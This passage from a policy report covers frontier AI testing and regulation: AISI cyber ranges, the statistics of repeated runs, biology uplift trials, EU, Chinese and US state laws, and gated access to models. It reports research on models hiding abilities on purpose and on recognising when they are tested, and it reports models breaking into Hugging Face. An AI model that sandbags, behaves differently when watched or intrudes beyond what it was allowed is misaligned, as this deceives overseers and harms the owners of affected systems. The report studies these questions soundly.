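| **Defences during the attack** | None | Automated protection, no human defenders |
| **Best result** | Claude Mythos Preview, 3 of 10 runs | GPT-6.2 Astra, 12 of 12 runs |

AISI cannot quantify how much harder Zero Energy is. It spent five months designing, building and securing the range and expected it to remain unbeaten for much longer, but models beat it the first time it was used. Twelve median runs cost only about $2,000 in model use, so tests are the scarce resource. An institute that needs five months to build each one could easily fall behind the models.

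Although the change over those eight months is clear, the ranking of the companies is still disputed. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compiled the public evidence, including the sceptics' point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. The Zero Energy range might settle such arguments, but AISI has so far reported results only for OpenAI's models, so nobody can yet use it to judge rival companies by the same standard. AISI plans to test other companies' models later.

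### What a number of runs can prove

Suppose that a model has the same chance p of succeeding each time it attempts a task, and that one attempt does not affect the next. The chance that it fails ten times in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of ten failures is the solution of

(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26.

If a model fails a task in all ten runs, its true success rate could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 runs without a success. At $168 a run, this would cost about $50,000, and more if failed runs use up their whole budget.

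An attacker can also keep trying. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all ten runs of a test, but a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in fifty attempts. Some models make repeated attempts very cheap. The Decoder reports that, according to AISI's figures, one long run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro.

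Successes are more informative. By the same reasoning, 12 successes in 12 attempts imply a true rate of at least 78% under the conditions of the test. The 3 successes in 10 attempts in April left a wide range, from roughly 7% to 65%, but a single success was enough to show that Mythos Preview could do the task. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that keeps repeating a test where the results are uncertain and stops where they are precise enough.

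AISI ran GPT-6.2 Astra twelve times on Zero Energy, a single network with one configuration mistake. More runs on that network would not show how the model performs on others, so the 78% is not an estimate of how often it would get into a bank. To estimate that, AISI would need to test the model on many different networks, each of which would take time to build.

A failed test also supports only a narrow conclusion. In April, Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system. AISI noted that the model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the result was little evidence of whether it could attack industrial equipment. The Decoder reported that a later version of Mythos completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version may have lacked the ability to attack industrial equipment, but its failure did not show that.

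### Scores that mislead

Testers who don't get the best performance out of a model will underestimate what it can do. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes), and AISI expected further gains beyond that. GPT-5.6 Sol might have beaten Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different prompts. AISI says it may slightly underestimate open-weight models because it did not tune its tests for them. A developer has months to learn to get the most out of its own model, whereas AISI had four days with GPT-6.2 Astra. Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company for longer, could narrow that gap.

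Some models might hide an ability during testing. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues had one team train models to underperform on purpose, and a second team could not reliably tell them apart from ordinary models. Further training on a correct example brought out the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved the ordinary models too, so a higher score afterwards did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. The setting was artificial because the researchers had created the deception themselves. Still, the result suggests that testers need permission to train a model as well as question it, which is more to ask of a developer.

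A model has to recognise a test before it can behave differently in one. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to sort records of tests from records of real use. Given one of each, the best model would rank the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for humans. Those models are now well over a year old. Anthropic's August risk report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

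Whether a model suspects a test matters less when measuring its abilities than when measuring its behaviour. A model that breaks into Zero Energy has shown that it can, whatever it believes about the network. But if it declines to attack a forbidden target, it may have done so because it suspected a test. Astra's rate of keeping to its security restrictions is therefore weaker evidence about its behaviour than its rate of breaking through AISI's defences is about its abilities.

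Contamination, OpenAI's worry about Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, inflates scores instead, because a model may remember answers without being able to solve similar problems. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), Liang, Garg and Moghaddam looked for signs that models remembered material from a popular programming test. They described a bug to a model and asked which file contained it, without showing the model the code. Models were right up to 76% of the time on projects in the test and at most 53% on projects outside it. Memory probably explains part of that gap, although well-known projects may also be easier to guess about.

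A new, private test like Zero Energy largely avoids contamination, but its secrecy makes it harder for others to check. If AISI gave the complete design to every developer and government that wanted to verify its findings, the test could end up in future models' training data. So rivals who distrust each other would have to trust the tester or find a way to inspect the test without copying it.

### From test scores to people

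In a hacking test the model does the work itself, but the usual worry about biology is that a model will help a person do something in a laboratory. A written test measures that help only indirectly. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that measured it in a real laboratory.

Researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. They gave 76 of them internet access without AI, and the other 77 internet access plus the leading models of mid-2025, with the models' safety filters off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone, with harmless material, on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Assessors judged the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

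The main measure of success was completing the three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) did so, a difference well within what chance would produce. People with AI did somewhat better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, and they got there about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Both groups still called YouTube their most helpful resource, and the AI users thought the models less useful as the weeks went by.

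The trial was too small to establish that the models were useless to novices. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. So few people finished in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the fact, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. That range is compatible with a slight hindrance or a substantial benefit, but it makes a tenfold effect of those models on novices very unlikely.

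The same models did very well on written biology tests, sometimes outscoring experts. This may be partly because experts write the test questions in technical language, while novices do not know what to ask or which answers are wrong. The models also often gave participants incorrect genetic sequences and reagents. Someone who looked only at the benchmarks would have overestimated how much the models helped these novices.

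A trial like this is the best kind of evidence about effects on people, but it is too slow for a release decision. The laboratory work ended in August 2025, and the results appeared in February 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5 while the participants were still working. The results therefore cannot show what a novice could do with a model from late 2026, or with one that also controls laboratory equipment.

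### Anthropic's judgement on biology

Anthropic has to decide without such a trial. It uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Hong's trial, which used novices, is relevant only to CB-1. A comparable trial for CB-2 would need many of those scarce experts.

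In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had crossed the CB-1 threshold but not the higher CB-2 threshold, though it called the CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that the model without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty. In November it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either.

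Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews most major releases, agreed with the November judgement in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). He is a critical reader, and in one heading of the same review he accuses Anthropic of gaslighting its readers about a risk from autonomous models. On biology, he was concerned that tests of this kind might give no warning before a sudden future jump in ability.

Past results in hacking make that doubt reasonable. AISI has had to raise its forecasts repeatedly this year, and GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy gave little sign that the next models would succeed every time. Anthropic's risk report also lists sudden changes with scale as a limitation. A good enough test could still catch a sudden jump in a new model's abilities before its public release. But the company's staff might already be using the model by then, and its safeguards would have to be ready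 at once.

Anthropic's practice partly allows for this. It gave the public version of Mythos 5.1 the same biological safeguards as its predecessor. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes strong biology safeguards on the public version of the new model too. These safeguards do not depend on Anthropic being right about CB-2, but nobody outside the company can require it to keep them.

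## Laws that give authorities power over release, 2023 to 2026

European Union law comes closest to letting an outsider require a developer to adopt safeguards. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to demand changes to a general-purpose model or its withdrawal from the European market. China checks chatbots before public release, mainly for forbidden content. In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier-model laws that mostly require developers to publish their safety rules and follow them.

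| | See documents | Test the model | Demand changes | Block or withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **European Union** | Yes, on request | Yes, with access to source code if necessary | Yes | Yes, but developers need no approval before release |
| **China** | Yes, before a public launch | Yes, mainly for content | Yes | Yes, for services offered to the public |
| **California** | Published safety frameworks and reports, plus confidential summaries of risks from internal use | No | No, but the state can sue a developer that breaks its own framework | No |
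| **New York (from 2027)** | As in California, plus a registration statement | No | As in California | Only if a large developer has not registered or paid its share of the costs |
| **Illinois (from 2027 and 2028)** | As in New York, plus redacted audit reports | No, but a private auditor checks compliance | As in California | Only if a large developer has not registered |

### The European Union can have a model withdrawn

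The EU's AI Act divides general-purpose models into two tiers. Developers of models above roughly 10²³ FLOP must write technical documentation and adopt a copyright policy. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk, meaning a danger serious enough to affect the Union as a whole. The developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission's AI Office can designate a smaller model that it considers just as risky. This power to designate partly answers the objection that a fixed compute threshold misses efficient models, but it only works if the office notices them.

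A developer whose model poses a systemic risk must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report incidents, and maintain cybersecurity, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The Act leaves the details to a voluntary Code of Practice. Developers that sign the code agree to have outsiders evaluate their models, unless a model is similar to one already considered safe or they cannot find suitable experts. Industry objected that this requirement went beyond the Act. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chaired the code's working group on technical risk mitigation, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework".

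In the European Commission's consolidated text of the Act, *Article 91* lets the AI Office request documents from a developer, for example if it doubts that the safeguards on a model's hacking abilities are good enough. If the documents are insufficient, *Article 92* lets the Office evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Office can also start an evaluation to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. The developer must provide access by a deadline or face a fine.

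Under Article 93, the Commission may request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before it can request measures to reduce a risk, an evaluation must have raised "serious and substantiated concern". A withdrawal doesn't require this and only has to be "necessary and appropriate", though a developer would very likely challenge one in court. The developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding before closing the case. Most disputes will probably end this way because it spares both sides a long legal process.

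A developer that ignores a request risks a fine. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for companies with a turnover above €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit is €600 million.

Stan also writes that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Article 92 does not mention timing, and it does not require a developer to submit a model or wait for a result before launch. The EU therefore has no licensing system of the kind researchers proposed in 2023. Its strongest power is to remove a model that is already on the market, which works well enough when the developer runs the model on its own machines. If the Commission withdrew an open-weight model such as DeepSeek V4-Pro, the developer would have to stop offering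 it in Europe, but downloaded copies would still run.

### What Brussels has done with its powers

The duties on developers began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, kept that date. It postponed the rules for certain high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and for those built into regulated products to August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The consolidated text of 27 July marks no changes to Articles 92 and 93.

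On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers, with extra questions for those whose models pose a systemic risk. Mätzler, whose firm represents such developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office had been very cooperative until then and now expects developers to have their documents ready. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. As far as is publicly known, it has not yet used its powers over models for anything beyond requesting information.

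The office may struggle to do much more. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). UK AISI needed five months to build one hard cyber range, and the EU's unit is responsible for many more kinds of risk, including large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights. The office can appoint outside experts, but few people have the skills, and developers want to hire them too.

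The office also depends on developers to tell it what has gone wrong. After OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, who helped lead the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. Benifei also urged the office to use its powers more actively, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The Code of Practice gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and two to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Those deadlines help only if developers accept that they cover incidents in the developers' own tests.

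### China tests mainly for content

Unlike the EU, China requires some AI services to get approval before release. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt research and internal use. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes ordinary chatbots, must undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities. The developer tests its model and submits the results to the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which can also run its own tests. Baidu opened its Ernie Bot to the general public on 31 August 2023, after receiving approval. Officials can also order a provider to correct violations and suspend its service if it refuses.

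The criteria are in a technical standard of February 2024, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service*, which became the basis of a national standard in 2025. Its main pass marks are these:

| What the developer checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
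| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

The last test prevents a model from passing by refusing everything. Developers draw the questions from larger banks, which they must keep up to date.

The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to subvert the state or damage national unity, and nine concern discrimination. The others concern commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The standard also includes a warning to developers about models that deceive people, copy themselves or help to make malicious software and biological weapons, but it sets no test or pass mark for these dangers.

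China's registration system mainly tests what a model writes. A model that could break into a hardened network might pass easily if it handled political questions as the regulator wants. The pass marks would also be far too low for dangerous abilities. A model can answer 15 of 300 forbidden questions and still pass, which may be tolerable for offensive text but not for instructions to make a pandemic pathogen. The Chinese authorities may test for such abilities separately without saying so publicly, but a foreign government cannot infer from a model's registration that they have.

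As a legal mechanism, though, the Chinese system has most of the features in the licensing proposals. It has a defined test, an authority that can refuse a launch, and a penalty for launching anyway.

### California after the veto

In 2024 California nearly gave courts power over release. SB 1047 would have forbidden developers to release a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, and required them to have a way to shut a model down completely. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and at least $100 million of computing to train, along with some costly modified versions. It would also have placed duties on companies that rent out computing power. Experts told CSIS that even staunch European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time.

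Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could "give the public a false sense of security" while smaller ones became just as dangerous. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recounts that critics made the same point about the bill's threshold and warned that it could also come to cover routine development. The criticism was fair, but it was less convincing as a reason to sign a weaker law a year later that also used a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and covered even fewer developers.

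After the veto, Newsom commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". SB 53, which he signed in September 2025, grew out of it. The law has been in force since 1 January 2026, and its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", which have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and have annual revenue above $500 million. They have to do four main things:

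- Publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and follow it.
- Publish a report when they release a new frontier model, with summaries of their risk assessments and of any outside evaluation.
- Send the state a confidential summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months.
- Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

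A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 makes a company's own framework legally binding, and California's attorney general can enforce it in court. But the company can still rewrite the framework, including to raise a limit it finds inconvenient, as long as it publishes any material change and its reasons within 30 days.

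The penalty is small as well. Lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The new maximum is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. If a company earns $10 million by breaking the framework and the fine is its only loss, it makes a profit even if it is certain to be caught. Public embarrassment and angry customers would add to its losses with or without the law.

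### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature went further at first. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act it passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating a rewrite, which the legislature then passed as a separate amendment. The amendment, as published by the New York State Senate, replaces the original article and removes the ban on risky deployment. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the required frameworks and transparency reports as identical to California's. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that it gives a new office in the Department of Financial Services the power to write rules. That office could make New York's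 law stricter in practice than its text suggests.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with the first state law that requires independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From 2028, an auditor with no financial interest in the developer will check every year whether the developer has substantially complied. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the state and the public get a redacted report.

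| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Starts** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Registration in 2027, frameworks and audits in 2028 |
| **Deadline for incident reports** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| **Outside audit** | Optional | Optional | Every year |
| **Registration** | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

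All three state laws use the same compute and revenue thresholds and set a 24-hour deadline when someone is in imminent danger, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). CSIS cites May 2026 estimates from Epoch AI that put three known models above 10²⁶ FLOP and about fifteen more between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. By that count, the EU's strictest duties apply to about six times as many models as the state laws. Both counts are probably too low, since developers often keep their compute figures secret.

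Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file and its share of the costs paid. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) lists a similar rule in Illinois. The New York rule resembles a licence, but the disclosure statement identifies the company and its owners, so a developer could comply in full and still release a model that the state considers dangerous.

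The Illinois audit has a similar limit. Auditors can detect that a developer skipped tests it promised to run, which no official in California is well placed to do, but they do not assess whether those tests were good enough or whether the model should have been released.

### Whether disclosure is enough

Supporters of these laws argue that governments know too little to do more. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three state laws for the American Enterprise Institute, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents disclosure as a way to gather the information that later policy will need. A regulator that had written approval tests in 2024 might well have focused on chatbots giving bad advice, and later had no test for a model that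 attacks networks on its own.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), by a Carnegie Endowment group led by Scott Singer and including Marta Ziosi, assesses SB 53 a year after it passed. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which rules made too early may lock in bad policy, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. The paper notes that some hypothetical risks became documented during that year, as models exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. The group calls the law "a critical first step" but wants California to strengthen independent evaluation, make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research.

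These are large gaps in a law whose purpose is to collect evidence. The Hugging Face incident shows one. Most of the state laws' categories of critical safety incident require an actual death, injury or catastrophe, and nobody is known to have been hurt when OpenAI's models broke in. The incident might count if the models deceptively subverted OpenAI's controls in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, but a company's lawyers could plausibly argue that they did not. The public learned of the incident because OpenAI disclosed it.

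SB 53's effect is also hard to judge, because OpenAI and Anthropic published safety frameworks and detailed test results before any state required them. The law should have more effect on developers that did less. The Future of Life Institute, quoted by CSIS, found in 2025 that only three of seven companies reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. The Carnegie group is also not fully independent, because one of its writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the 2025 California report that proposed the law's approach and has since joined Anthropic.

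The main reply is that disclosure does not stop anything. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that California has no systematic way to check compliance and has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Newsom himself said that the law "does a little, not enough".

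GPT-6 Astra went on sale two days after OpenAI announced the model's Critical rating. Even with perfect disclosure, California could not have delayed the release, because SB 53 provides no way to do so. An official who found the safeguards inadequate could have complained or looked for a breach of OpenAI's framework. The Commission could have opened an evaluation, but probably could not have finished it in two days.

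Approval is still not the better choice at every stage. An authority that has to approve releases needs tests it trusts and people who can run them, and disclosure can help it get both. But disclosure prevents harm only if someone who reads the documents can act on them. In the three states, those able to act are mostly the developer, its customers and, after a breach, a court.

### Who gets to make the rules

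The Trump administration wants one light national standard and has spent a year trying to clear away stricter state laws. This is called pre-emption: a valid federal law overrides state laws that conflict with it. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation and dropped it. The administration then tried other routes, which Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) traces:

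- Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, created a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. It also threatened states that have "onerous" AI laws with the loss of some broadband funding.
- In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that a law like Colorado's AI Act is pre-empted where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme.

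None of these is a statute. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center argues that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to erase state laws. Pressure can still lead a state to weaken its law without a court ruling. In May, Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law based on notices, before any judge had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. The original act covered ordinary automated decisions rather than frontier models. As of August, KPMG considered it unclear whether the administration would challenge the three frontier laws.

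The International Center for Law & Economics argues for pre-emption because one state's restrictive law can become a national standard in practice, since a company cannot easily build a different product for each state. California's voters would then, it argues, be deciding for everyone else. So far this argument is weaker for frontier models than it is in theory, because the three state laws share most of their definitions. Latham & Watkins expects developers that already comply in California and New York to need only modest changes for Illinois until the audits begin there. Illinois officials may also accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule instead.

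Opponents worry that Congress will remove the state laws and put little in their place. ARI argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that states should keep their full authority until Congress has enacted and implemented a strong federal framework. After that, ARI would accept federal control in areas tied to national security, such as cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. This order is reasonable because a weak federal law that blocked state audits would leave less outside checking than there is now.

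In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed pre-empting state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the three state laws. On 19 November Trahan called instead for "floor preemption", which would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in force. Somebody would have to decide which laws are stricter, which is not obvious when one state demands faster incident reports and another demands audits.

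By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding the state rules, so California's law remains in force and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Democrats will control the House from January, but Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, that the president, who favours light regulation, could still veto any bill.

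## Restricted access to the most capable models, from April 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but kept it off general sale. It gave the model to roughly 50 organisations that maintain important software, on condition that they used it only for cybersecurity. Anthropic therefore had to decide who should get the model, whereas developers had mostly been deciding whether to release one. No American law required Anthropic to hold the model back. Its own safety framework did not require it either, according to a footnote in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

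### The evidence for holding it back

Early signs in training suggested that the model would be unusually capable, so Anthropic, for the first time, spent 24 hours checking a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. Staff got an early version on 24 February. In tests, the model found flaws in major operating systems and browsers that the software's developers didn't know about, called zero-days, and turned them into working attacks. Defenders can use the same skill to find and fix flaws, but Anthropic concluded that wide access would also speed up attacks.

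Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the access programme of that name, describes three of the discoveries:

- A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it.
- A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, was in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without noticing anything wrong.
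- Several flaws in the core of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, together let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine.

The developers of the affected software had already fixed these flaws, so outsiders could check them. For many other flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a text. Nobody can work out the text from the hash, but once Anthropic releases the details, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had them in April. Publishing a hash supports a capability claim without helping attackers. It proves when Anthropic knew of a flaw, but not that the model found it without help.

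In UK AISI's tests that month, Mythos Preview completed an attack on a simulated network in 3 of 10 runs, which independently supported the claim. The case for withholding the model also depended on the lack of good filters. Anthropic said it needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and it planned to try new ones on a less capable model first.

### Who got in

Anthropic named 11 launch partners: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the hardware makers Apple, Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The named partners included Google, which develops rival models, but not OpenAI.

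Partners could use the model to look for flaws in their own code, test finished programs without seeing the source code, secure devices and simulate attacks on their systems. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

In June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations, based in more than 15 countries, to Project Glasswing and stated its selection criterion more clearly. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that a successful attack on any of these partners' code could be catastrophic, and that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each partner also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program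 to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, were also given access.

This was a sensible way to choose the first 200 because it favours software that many others depend on, so each fix protects a lot of people. But a town's water company would never qualify under a threshold of 100 million people. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the best tools.

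### Filters, tiers and identity checks

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos-class models for the general public. Filters called classifiers look for risky requests about hacking or biology and send them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic set the filters cautiously and told Axios they would also divert some legitimate security work (*Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, 2026). Partners in the restricted programme could upgrade to Mythos 5.

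Since 6 October, security professionals have been able to apply for looser filters at three levels, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Work allowed** | Analysing malicious software, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Authorised simulated attacks, building attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
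| **Who can apply** | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| **What they must show** | Identity, a description of their security work, basic security controls | Also a record of security testing, background checks and stricter controls | Also authority to test such systems, and a need that the middle tier does not meet |
| **Number of users** | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
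| **Target for a decision** | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

All three tiers include Mythos models. In September, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page still described access to Mythos 5.1 as limited to "a small set of vetted organizations". A month later, an independent researcher could apply with a paid account, a passport and possibly a live selfie. The lowest tier keeps more of the safeguards, but access is restricted in a very different way than it was in April.

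Checks at this level can be quick. AppSec Santa (2026), a site for security practitioners, describes a researcher whom Claude's filters blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved that afternoon, under an earlier version of the programme. Quick approval helps defenders, but a criminal with a genuine passport can also pass an identity check. Anthropic therefore also monitors approved users for misuse, and normally keeps their data to do so. It forbids extortion, mass destruction of data and certain other activities in every tier.

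Many companies use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic decides whether to approve these customers, who must prove that they control their cloud accounts, usually by running a command. The cloud providers could in principle check the customers themselves, as the licensing proposals of 2023 would have required data centres to do. Most customers of Amazon's Bedrock service cannot join because Bedrock does not yet let people review automated safety warnings.

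| Means of control | Who decides | What an excluded user can do |
|---|---|---|
| **Access tier** | Anthropic, working with the US government on the top tier | Apply again after seven days |
| **Identity check** | Anthropic | Correct the details and apply again |
| **Filter** | Software that Anthropic configures | Report a mistaken block, or apply for a tier |
| **Cloud account** | Anthropic, within the limits of what the provider supports | Try another provider |
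| **Suspension** | Anthropic, at its "sole discretion" if it sees a breach of its policies | The programme's rules offer no appeal |

The US government can also force a suspension, as it did in June when export controls cut off both Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists reasons for rejecting an organisation. Some are straightforward, such as failing to prove its identity, but others require political judgement. Anthropic considers whether a government could compel an organisation to hand over access, and it is more cautious about those that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. A rejected applicant can send better evidence, but Anthropic itself reviews it.

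### OpenAI's version

OpenAI launched its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026, two months before Project Glasswing. The programme began with automated identity checks and later added tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Individuals verify their own identity, and companies can request access for a team. OpenAI asks companies on the request form how they intend to use the programme and makes their answers part of the contract, so a false answer could put the customer in breach.

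Approved users get models with fewer restrictions, such as GPT-5.4-Cyber and a variant of GPT-5.5. According to Botcrawl's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access for Cyber With GPT-5.4-Cyber for Verified Defenders*, OpenAI reasons that the risk depends on who is using a model and how, as well as on what the model can do.

OpenAI began with identity checks for many users, while Anthropic began by choosing a few partners. By October the two systems looked very similar, with a filtered model for the public and looser filters for people the company had vetted. Each company makes its own access decisions, and no public body is known to hear appeals. Someone rejected by one company can try the other, which gives applicants some protection against arbitrary refusal but also gives attackers a second chance to get access.

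### Anthropic's pause in November

All of this depends heavily on the filters, because most users of a public model never go through a detailed check. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He said the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). The pause had already delayed some launches, but it did not affect Fable 5.2, which was public by then.

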